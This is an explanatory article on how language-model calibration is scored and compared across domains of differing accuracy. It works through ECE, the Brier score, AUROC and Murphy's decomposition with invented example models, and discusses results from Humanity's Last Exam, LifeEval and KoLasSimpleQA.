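# Comparing language model calibration across domains where accuracy differs

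## What is measured when a model's confidence is scored

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence attached to a prediction and how often predictions with that confidence turn out to be right. The standard example is weather forecasting, where it should rain on about seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The same test applies to a large language model when people need to know which of its answers to rely on. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

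Comparing two calibration scores is harder than producing one, because accuracy differs between models and, for a single model, between subjects. Suppose two models attach full confidence to every answer. The model with fewer mistakes automatically gets the better calibration score, even though both express the same confidence, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. A difference between two scores may therefore reflect confidence, accuracy or both. Published calibration results are also scarce. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer the count as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

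### The record behind every score

For each question, a researcher records the model's answer, a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the answer is correct, and a label *z*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" with confidence 0.8, the pair (*c*, *z*) is (0.8, 0). The usual scores are calculated only from these pairs, so they do not depend on how the question was worded or whether a wrong answer was nearly right. The model's base accuracy, *a*, is the share of answers with *z* = 1.

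The confidence score and the correctness label must describe the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026) make this an explicit rule in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* because it is easy to break. A researcher may pair the model's probability for the reference answer (the one in the answer key) with a label for the answer the model gave. When Kim and Kang deliberately scored the reference answer instead, using the same prompt that had produced the model's answers, average confidence fell by 0.458.

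Assigning the label *z* also requires deciding whether answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same. A matching rule is the procedure for deciding this, and the grader is the person, program or model whose verdict becomes *z*. The decision is trivial for multiple-choice questions. For an essay it may hardly make sense, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard how to define correctness and confidence for open-ended text as an unsolved problem.

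### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is a percentage stated by the model. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chat models for a best guess and the probability that it was right. They also tried verbal phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, and it is what a user sees.

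Token probabilities are the second common source of confidence scores. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and its output includes a probability for each. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer grows longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.36 from the product but about 0.71 from the geometric mean. The calculation is simpler for multiple-choice questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one.

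Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a variant called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had the model produce an answer, showed it that answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the confidence. This measures confidence that the answer is correct, rather than the probability of one wording of it. A correct answer that can be worded in many ways can have a low probability in each wording.

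The remaining common source is agreement among repeated answers, or self-consistency. Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, returned the most frequent one, and used its share of the ten as its probability. If seven of the ten agree, *c* is 0.7. Because the ten answers rarely match word for word, they used another language model to judge which were equivalent, so a matching rule affects *c* as well as *z*. Some methods combine sources. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that groups the repeated answers and averages the stated percentages within the largest group.

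These sources can give quite different numbers for the same answer, and even the number from one source depends on how the researcher reads it. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. They kept every answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read its token probabilities. The mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether the token probability or the stated percentage looked better calibrated. Measured differences between two models may therefore have little to do with the models if researchers used different sources or prompts.

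### Domains, calibration and discrimination

A domain is a set of questions of one kind that a researcher scores together, such as those on one school subject, in one language or from one benchmark (a standard test set). *I-CALM* (2026), for example, breaks down GPT-4o mini's results on a large multiple-choice test by subject area. Questions are out-of-domain when they are unlike those developers used to train or tune either the model or the method that produces its confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports a test of the second kind, in which a separate component learned to assign confidence from mathematical reasoning and then had to assign it for factual questions. Out-of-domain questions need not be harder, so accuracy on them may fall a great deal, slightly or not at all.

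A model is calibrated in a domain if, for every confidence level *c* that occurs, a share *c* of the answers given with that confidence is correct. In symbols, P(*z* = 1 | *c*) = *c*, where *z* = 1 means that the answer is correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a simple example: of ten answers with confidence 0.7, seven should be right, and if only four are, the model is miscalibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers rather than a single answer, and *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) accordingly defines it relative to a population. The same model can therefore be calibrated in one domain and miscalibrated in another.

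Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model with confidence 0.3 on all its correct answers and 0.2 on all its wrong ones discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained a model on trivia to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When they tested it on arithmetic, programming and story completion, its predictions still separated the questions it could answer from those it could not, to a significant degree, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

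Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in some domain and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated in that domain, because exactly 70% of the answers with that confidence are correct. But its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones, so a user can't tell which answers to double-check. The 0.7 can still help the user decide whether to consult the model in this domain at all. A model that always gives the same confidence is calibrated only in domains where its accuracy equals that confidence. If this model is right half the time in another domain, 0.7 is too high there.

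### Three scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. For both, 0 is the best score. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

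Papers treat ties differently, so the method used should be stated. The formula published by Steyvers and colleagues gives no credit for a tied pair, so a constant-confidence model would score 0 instead of 0.5. Ties hardly matter for token probabilities, which are seldom equal, but they matter a good deal for stated percentages, because a model may reuse the same few round numbers.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each, half of the answers correct on average, and gave every answer a confidence of 0.5. The ECE was 0.00, the same as for an oracle with confidence 1 on every correct answer and 0 on every wrong one. But the constant confidence had a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50, while the oracle had 0.00 and 1.00. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, describe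 a less confident oracle, with 0.75 on every correct answer and 0.25 on every wrong one. Any cut-off between those values separates the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but this oracle's ECE is 0.25, far worse than the 0.00 of the uninformative constant.

For this reason, some studies don't rely on ECE alone. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which breaks its results down by language, reports all three scores because ECE can be low even when confidence does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This is sensible, but it leaves open what to conclude when the three scores disagree.

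### Two kinds of comparison

A claim that one result is "better calibrated" than another may compare one model across several domains or two models within one domain. Tian and colleagues report figures that allow both comparisons. When prompted for one guess and its probability, ChatGPT had an ECE of 0.068 on TriviaQA (trivia), 0.234 on SciQ (school science) and 0.389 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Only the questions differ between these three scores, since the model and prompt are the same. GPT-4, with the same prompt, had 0.024, 0.201 and 0.350. Comparing the two models on TriviaQA, 0.068 against 0.024, looks at different answers to the same questions.

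Accuracy can vary both when two models answer the same questions and when one model is tested in two domains, but the remedies differ. With two models, a researcher can pick out the questions both got wrong and check which model was more confident about them. This does not work for one model in two domains, such as trivia and science, because the two sets share no questions. A claim that one model "keeps its calibration out of domain" better than another combines both comparisons, so it depends on four scores and up to four different base accuracies.

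In either case, the choice of score can change which results look better calibrated. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tests models language by language. For Llama 3, Chinese had the worst ECE, at 41.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but its Brier score of 19.56 was the second best outside English. The paper treats this as an anomaly in a language where the model's capability had collapsed, and advises against interpreting calibration scores wherever accuracy is at or below chance. The two scores can also disagree without such a collapse, as a small invented example shows.

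### Three models in two domains

Suppose models X, Y and Z each answer 100 questions in a familiar domain and 100 in a domain unfamiliar to all three. In both domains, X assigns a confidence of 0.4 to every answer and Y assigns 0.9. Z uses two values, 0.9 and 0.5. Because there are so few distinct values, we can compute expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping answers with identical confidence.

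| Domain | Model | Confidence and number of correct answers | Base accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | X | 0.4 on 100 (70 right) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| Familiar | Y | 0.9 on 100 (90 right) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Familiar | Z | 0.9 on 80 (78 right), 0.5 on 20 (8 right) | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.074 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar | X | 0.4 on 100 (40 right) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
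| Unfamiliar | Y | 0.9 on 100 (80 right) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | Z | 0.9 on 50 (30 right), 0.5 on 50 (10 right) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.290 | 0.71 |

X's ECE in the familiar domain is the distance from 0.4 to 0.70, or 0.30. Z's AUROC in the unfamiliar domain is calculated by pairing each of its 40 correct answers with each of its 60 wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 of the 2,400 pairs, and the two tie in 1,000. Counting each tie as half gives 1,700 out of 2,400, or 0.71.

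In the familiar domain, Y has the best ECE, and Z has the best Brier score and AUROC. In the unfamiliar domain, X has the best ECE, Y has the best Brier score, and Z has the best AUROC.

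## Expected calibration error when accuracy changes

Model X gives every answer a confidence of 0.40 in both domains. Its accuracy falls from 0.70 in the familiar domain to 0.40 in the unfamiliar one, where it happens to match that confidence, so its ECE goes from the worst of the three models to the best.

### The formula

In the average that defines ECE, each group of answers counts in proportion to its size:

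ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum runs over all groups b, where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and mean confidence. When confidence takes many values, the researcher must choose the group boundaries, which introduces estimation error.

In the familiar domain, Z gives 80 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 78 of them right, so accuracy in that group is 0.975 and the gap is 0.075. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.5 and gets 8 right, for an accuracy of 0.4 and a gap of 0.1. ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08. In the unfamiliar domain, accuracy is 0.6 for answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 for answers with a confidence of 0.5. Both gaps are 0.3, so ECE is also 0.3.

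The signed gap is a simpler measure that uses no groups. It is mean confidence minus base accuracy. For Z in the familiar domain it is 0.82 − 0.86 = −0.04, half the size of the ECE, because Z is underconfident in one group and overconfident in the other, and the two errors partly cancel. In the unfamiliar domain Z is overconfident in both groups, so the signed gap is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, the same as the ECE.

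Whenever mean confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every group, ECE equals mean confidence minus base accuracy, because the absolute value signs in the formula make no difference. It then doesn't matter which answers received the high confidence. If Z's confidence values were reshuffled among its 100 unfamiliar answers so that each group contained 20 correct answers, the gaps would become 0.5 and 0.1. ECE would still be 0.30, even though the confidence values would no longer help identify which answers were right.

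### What a loss of accuracy adds

Let m1 be a model's mean confidence on its correct answers and m0 its mean confidence on its wrong ones. With base accuracy *a*, mean confidence over all answers is a × m1 + (1 − a) × m0. Subtracting *a* gives the signed gap:

signed gap = m0 − a × (1 − m1 + m0)

Suppose the model moves to a harder domain, where it makes more mistakes but its mean confidence on right answers (m1) and on wrong answers (m0) stays the same. Each point of accuracy lost then adds (1 − m1 + m0) points to the signed gap, and adds the same amount to ECE if every group is overconfident. Overconfident groups remain overconfident as accuracy falls, as long as the full distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers stay fixed, because correct answers become rarer in every group.

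If m1 = 0.9 and m0 = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.9. The gap is then 0.08 at an accuracy of 0.80 and 0.17 at an accuracy of 0.70, so a 10-point drop in accuracy adds 9 points of ECE.

The multiplier is 1 minus the difference between m1 and m0, so it shrinks as the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widens. It is zero only for a model with confidence 1 on everything it gets right and 0 on everything it gets wrong. At the other extreme, a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*. Yang and colleagues derive ECE = |a − q| for such a model, so its ECE rises by one point for every point of accuracy lost while it is overconfident. For example, Y's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.10. X starts out underconfident, so losing 30 points of accuracy lowers its ECE by 30 points. If its accuracy fell below 0.40, its ECE would start to rise.

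Z's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but its ECE still depends heavily on its accuracy. In the familiar domain, its mean confidence is about 0.86 on right answers and 0.56 on wrong ones. In the unfamiliar domain, its accuracy is 0.40 and its ECE is 0.30. Its ECE there would have been 0.28 if its confidence on right and wrong answers had been distributed exactly as in the familiar domain. The drop in accuracy therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase in ECE from 0.08 in the familiar domain.

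### Whether the higher score is deserved

ECE is fair to models in hard domains from the standpoint of someone who uses them there. When Z answers an unfamiliar question with confidence 0.9, the answer is right only 60% of the time, and a user who relies on the 0.9 will make bad decisions however that number came about. Keeping m1 and m0 fixed is not neutral either, because a model that recognised the difficulty of the questions would have lowered its confidence on both right and wrong answers. In the example with m1 = 0.9 and m0 = 0.8, accuracy falls by 10 points while mean confidence falls by only one, from 0.88 to 0.87. At these values of m1 and m0, the signed gap is zero only when accuracy is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The model is overconfident on the whole below that accuracy and underconfident above it.

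A model's ECE can change between domains even when its behaviour does not, so it is a mistake to treat the score as a fixed trait of the model. X behaves the same way in both domains but has an ECE of 0.30 in one and 0 in the other. We can't predict its ECE in a third domain from either figure unless we also know its accuracy there. Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In the unfamiliar domain, X has an ECE of 0 and Y has an ECE of 0.10, but X does not adapt to difficulty any better than Y. X scores better because its fixed confidence is closer to its accuracy.

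A high ECE may also be easy to correct. Subtracting 0.3 from each of Z's confidence values in the unfamiliar domain gives 0.6 and 0.2, which are exactly the two groups' accuracies, so ECE drops to zero. Anyone with enough graded answers from that domain could find this correction. The same subtraction would worsen calibration in the familiar domain, where Z is slightly underconfident overall. Z cannot tell which domain it is in, and ECE from a single domain doesn't measure whether a model has that ability.

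Comparisons of real models show the same dependence on accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared differences in ECE with differences in accuracy for pairs of models on several datasets, and found a correlation of −0.67 over 40 points (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, and the difference in ECE tended to be larger when the accuracy gap was larger. The correlation alone isn't enough to determine how much of this follows arithmetically from the difference in accuracy, because stronger models might also be better at judging their own answers. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared models after reweighting their answers to equal accuracy.

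### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures from a very hard domain come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. Each model gave an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps count for more, and on the same groups the result is never lower than ECE. For Z the difference is negligible. In the familiar domain, RMS error is about 0.081 and ECE is 0.080, and in the unfamiliar domain both are 0.30.

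The table below gives their results on the questions without images, which all eight models could attempt. The models date from January 2025 or earlier. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 88 | 90 |
| Grok 2 | 3.2 | 89 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 87 | 92 |
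| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | 89 |
| o1 | 7.8 | 84 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 | 73 | 82 |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4 | 80 | 93 |

If a model gave every answer the same confidence, the sum of its accuracy and calibration error would equal that confidence. In general, the sum is an upper limit on mean confidence, because RMS error is never smaller than the signed gap. For seven of the eight models, the sum lies between 87 and 93. Models that all gave about 90% confidence and differed only in accuracy would produce much the same table. From GPT-4o to o3-mini, calibration error falls by 8 points while accuracy rises by 11, so there is no reason to conclude that o3-mini is better at assessing its own answers. DeepSeek-R1, the eighth model, is less accurate than o3-mini but has a lower calibration error, and its mean confidence was at most about 82%.

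Results had changed little by June 2025. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that every accuracy listed on the leaderboard that month was below 30% and most calibration errors were above 70%.

The way Phan and colleagues collected the questions also raises the calibration error. Before a contributor could submit a question, several models had to attempt it. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question qualified only if at most one model succeeded. From over 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed and went on to human reviewers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design.

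Such a filter can make a calibrated model look badly overconfident. Y is perfectly calibrated in the familiar domain, where it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly at confidence 0.9. On a test built from only the ten questions Y got wrong, its accuracy would be 0 and its confidence would still be 0.9, so its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.90.

The real filter was less severe than this, because a model does not always repeat its mistakes and because the filter used only four of the eight models in the table: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their average calibration error is 85.5%, compared with 81% for the other four, but this small difference may have other causes. An error in the answer key can also make a correct answer look like a confident mistake. The grading model was also instructed to record 100% confidence when a response gave none.

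The filter does not fully explain the models' calibration error, because it can only preserve high confidence that was already there. A model that could identify these questions as exceptionally hard would have reported low confidence and had a small error. Phan and colleagues similarly argue that models with such low accuracy should recognise their uncertainty. But without the models' confidence on the discarded questions, nobody can tell how much of the 80-odd-point error comes from poor judgement and how much from selection.

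Phan and colleagues also describe the high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination and give two counterexamples. A model that always answers wrongly, with 0% confidence, hallucinates every time but has a calibration error of zero. If the model instead always answers correctly, still with 0% confidence, it never hallucinates but has an error of 100%.

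Kalai and colleagues point out that even if an answer marked 0% doesn't present a falsehood as fact, withholding it may be better in many applications, particularly when users disregard low-confidence warnings. Their objection also seems right for the simpler reason that the accuracy column already gives the share of wrong answers, and calibration error mixes that share with something else.

### The hard-easy effect

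Humanity's Last Exam contains only very hard questions. Testing how confidence responds to difficulty requires questions that differ in difficulty and little else. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) introduces such a set, called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers did not need to wait for outcomes or estimate difficulty from the models' mistakes. A narrower range makes the question harder, and this is evident from the question itself.

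Across 11 models, mean confidence at the 1-year range was 34.2%, while the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. At the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. On average, the models were overconfident by 24.6 points at the 1-year range and underconfident by 11.5 points at the 20-year range. Confidence rose by only 46 points between the two ranges, while the probability of being right rose by 82.

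Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern across ordinary question sets. Most models were overconfident on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That 9-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. With more easy sets and fewer hard ones, the same models would have looked less overconfident, or not overconfident at all.

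Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s, but they disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Michael and colleagues, following Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), consider a statistical explanation the most parsimonious. On this account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. Regression to the mean then produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, without any motive.

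Noise in a model's reported confidence can produce the hard-easy effect even when the model has no general tendency toward overconfidence. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy, with a 0.9 chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 0.5 chance. For each question, the model reports the right chance three quarters of the time and the other value a quarter of the time. Its mean confidence is then 0.8 on the easy questions, which is 0.1 too low, and 0.6 on the hard ones, which is 0.1 too high. Over the whole set, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7.

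However, calling this an artefact can mislead, because the noise is in the confidence that users see. Only 80% of the answers this model gives with confidence 0.9 are right, and its ECE over the full set is 0.10.

A calibrated model can appear miscalibrated when researchers define difficulty by whether it answered correctly. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might have confidence 0.7 on every question. If a researcher labels the questions it got wrong as hard and the rest as easy, the model appears overconfident by 0.7 on hard questions and underconfident by 0.3 on easy ones. The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam comes close to defining difficulty this way. LifeEval avoids the problem because the range in years and the life tables determine difficulty before any model answers.

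LifeEval does not rule out the noise explanation, and some of its results fit it well. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also had a much weaker hard-easy effect. LifeEval measures this effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is about 0 if confidence follows difficulty fully and about 1 if it does not respond. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, which means it scarcely adjusted its confidence to the range it was given.

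Noise of this kind can't account for all of the miscalibration. The six other models had a mean confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%, and symmetrical mix-ups would not produce that excess confidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that models, like people, are unaware of some of what they don't know.

These results also show that ECE can support a comparison between models when their accuracy is nearly equal. The life tables limit how accurate any guess on LifeEval can be, and most models came close to that limit. The reasoning models averaged 54.2% accuracy and the rest 52.8%, while their average ECEs were 0.037 and 0.150. A 1.4-point difference in accuracy can explain very little of an 11-point difference in ECE, so the reasoning models' lower ECE does reflect better-calibrated confidence. The slope is closer than ECE to what we want to measure, since it describes how a model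 adjusts when questions get harder, but it comes from one unusual task. Michael and colleagues caution that LifeEval may not generalise, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

### General and language-specific knowledge

Outside such a controlled task, moving to another domain changes both the difficulty and the subject matter, as in KoLasSimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in nine languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted Wikipedia articles by the number of other languages with an article on the same topic. They used the topics covered in the most languages for the general domain, with questions such as the capital of Lombardy, and topics covered in only one language for the language-specific domain, with questions about local people, places and traditions.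 Unlike the selection for Humanity's Last Exam, theirs did not depend on whether models had failed.

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models and calculated ECE with ten groups. They summarised performance with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. The F-score equals accuracy when a model attempts every question and is somewhat higher otherwise.

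| Domain | Average F-score (%) | Average ECE, original language | Average ECE, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 74.5 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Language-specific | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The F-score, averaged over the 12 models on questions in the original language, falls by 52 points between the two domains, while ECE rises by 37. An overconfident model that kept its mean confidence unchanged would gain as much ECE as it lost in accuracy, so a drop of this size is more than enough to produce the increase. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are significantly worse calibrated in the language-specific domain. This is correct, and it matters to anyone who asks about local history in Thai or Hungarian. The models' accuracy is far lower in that domain and their confidence does not fall enough to match, but this does not show that their confidence is worse at separating correct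 answers from incorrect ones.

When the researchers translated language-specific questions into English, the models generally answered them less accurately, yet average ECE fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. Lower accuracy alone should have raised an overconfident model's ECE, so the models were probably less confident in English. The change is small, though, and results may vary considerably among the 12 models averaged.

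Reasoning models had five of the six lowest ECEs when Jiang and colleagues averaged each model's ECE over both domains, with and without translation. One of the five, QwQ-Plus, had an F-score of only 58.4% in the general domain. Its average ECE was still lower than that of at least six of the seven conventional models, most of which had higher F-scores in both domains. Although accuracy strongly influences ECE, it does not by itself determine how the models rank.

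### When confidence hardly varies

Accuracy affects expected calibration error most when a model gives nearly the same confidence to every answer. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found this to be common in a study of scientific question answering with 685,000 long-form responses from up to 20 models. In a separate experiment, they had models choose among the labels A to D and used the probability of the chosen label as confidence. Many instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow users' requests) put almost all the probability on a single label, whatever the question, although Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated probability on one label, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more widely.

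When a model's confidence is close to 1 on every answer, its ECE is close to 1 − *a*, so ranking such models by ECE is essentially ranking them by accuracy. Müller and colleagues also warn that ECE can be deceptively low when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range that happens to be near its average accuracy, as it does for Y in the familiar domain. They therefore print the ECE values alongside a calibration plot, which shows the accuracy and number of answers at each confidence level.

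The same caution applies to Müller and colleagues' own results. ECE was substantially higher on mathematical and expert-level science questions than on a broad test of factual knowledge, and they infer that token probabilities become unreliable when a task requires several steps of reasoning. They may be right, but if a model's confidence is always near 1, its ECE would rise by the same amount on any set of questions that lowered its accuracy equally, whether those questions required many steps of reasoning or recall of an obscure fact.

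## The Brier score and its dependence on accuracy

In the unfamiliar domain, X has the best ECE but Y has the best Brier score. ECE averages confidence and accuracy within each group before comparing them. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, compares confidence with the outcome one answer at a time, squares the difference and then averages the squares:

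Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

The sum runs over all N answers. An answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 if correct and 0.81 if wrong. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, point out that Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and so runs from 0 to 2. When the only outcomes are right and wrong, the original gives exactly twice the value of the formula above, so scores from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same version.

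### Why honest confidence scores best

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c. The loss is (1 − c)² with probability p and c² otherwise, so the expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence c affects only the term (c − p)², which is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. A score is proper if no stated confidence does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other confidence does worse on average. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1.

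Squaring the difference is essential because, with absolute differences, a model would do best by exaggerating its confidence. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct would have an expected loss of 0.42 at confidence 0.7 and only 0.30 at confidence 1. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that neither the mean absolute error nor the signed gap is strictly proper. A constant confidence can bring ECE to 0, so ECE does not reward a model for distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

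Properness concerns only the confidence attached to an answer, but a language model also chooses the answer. The model in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample, which is always wrong and has 0% confidence, would therefore also have a perfect Brier score. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when designing *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, which are separate programs that predict from a question whether a language model will answer it correctly. If they had ranked pairs of model and assessor only by the quality of the predictions, a pair whose model always fails would have ranked first. Their main measures therefore also take the model's accuracy into account.

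### What a fixed confidence shows

For a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q*, a share *a* of the answers has loss (1 − q)² and the rest have loss q². This simplifies to

Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

At q = 0.9 the score is 0.81 − 0.8a, so each additional percentage point of accuracy lowers it by 0.008. Y's accuracy falls by 10 points between the two domains, and its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.17. At q = 0.5 the score is 0.25 at any accuracy. When q is below 0.5, higher accuracy raises the score. X, with its fixed confidence of 0.4, scores 0.30 in the familiar domain and 0.24 in the unfamiliar one, where it gets 30 fewer answers right.

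Yang and colleagues prove that the Brier score changes linearly with accuracy whenever the distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers stay fixed, even if confidence is not constant. If a is accuracy, L1 is the mean squared error on right answers, and L0 is the mean squared error on wrong answers, then Brier = a × L1 + (1 − a) × L0.

In the familiar domain, Z's L1 is about 0.03 and its L0 is 0.33. If these values stayed the same in the unfamiliar domain, where accuracy is 0.40, Z's Brier score there would be 0.21. The actual score is 0.29, up from 0.074 in the familiar domain, so lower accuracy accounts for a little under two thirds of the rise. The rest arises because Z gives high confidence to a larger share of its mistakes, assigning 0.9 to 2 of its 14 wrong answers in the familiar domain and to 20 of 60 in the unfamiliar one. ECE barely reflects this change, since lower accuracy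 explains nearly all of its increase by the same test.

### Murphy's decomposition

Among the answers that share a confidence value c_k, let acc_k be the share that is correct. By the same algebra as for a single answer, their average loss is (c_k − acc_k)² + acc_k(1 − acc_k). Averaging over the groups splits the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration and the loss that would remain if every confidence equalled its group's accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues trace this two-part split to work by Sanders in 1963.

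Allan Murphy divided the remaining loss again in 1973. The group accuracies average out to *a*, so the average of acc_k(1 − acc_k) is a(1 − a) minus the variance of the group accuracies around *a*. With n_k answers in group k, this gives

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − acc_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(acc_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, is an error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs strongly between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on base accuracy and is greatest, at 0.25, when half the answers are correct.

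In the familiar domain, Z's two groups have accuracies of 0.975 and 0.4, against an overall accuracy of 0.86. Reliability is 0.8 × 0.075² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0065. Resolution is 0.8 × 0.115² + 0.2 × 0.46² = 0.0529, and uncertainty is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. The Brier score is 0.0065 − 0.0529 + 0.1204 = 0.074. In the unfamiliar domain, the score is 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.29. The score rises by 0.216, of which about 0.12 comes from higher uncertainty, about 0.08 from worse calibration and about 0.01 from lower resolution.

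### Why accurate domains look good

In the unfamiliar domain, Y has a better Brier score than X (0.17 against 0.24), even though X is perfectly calibrated there and Y is overconfident by 0.1. Neither has any resolution. Y scores better only because it answers more questions correctly, which makes its uncertainty term 0.16 compared with X's 0.24.

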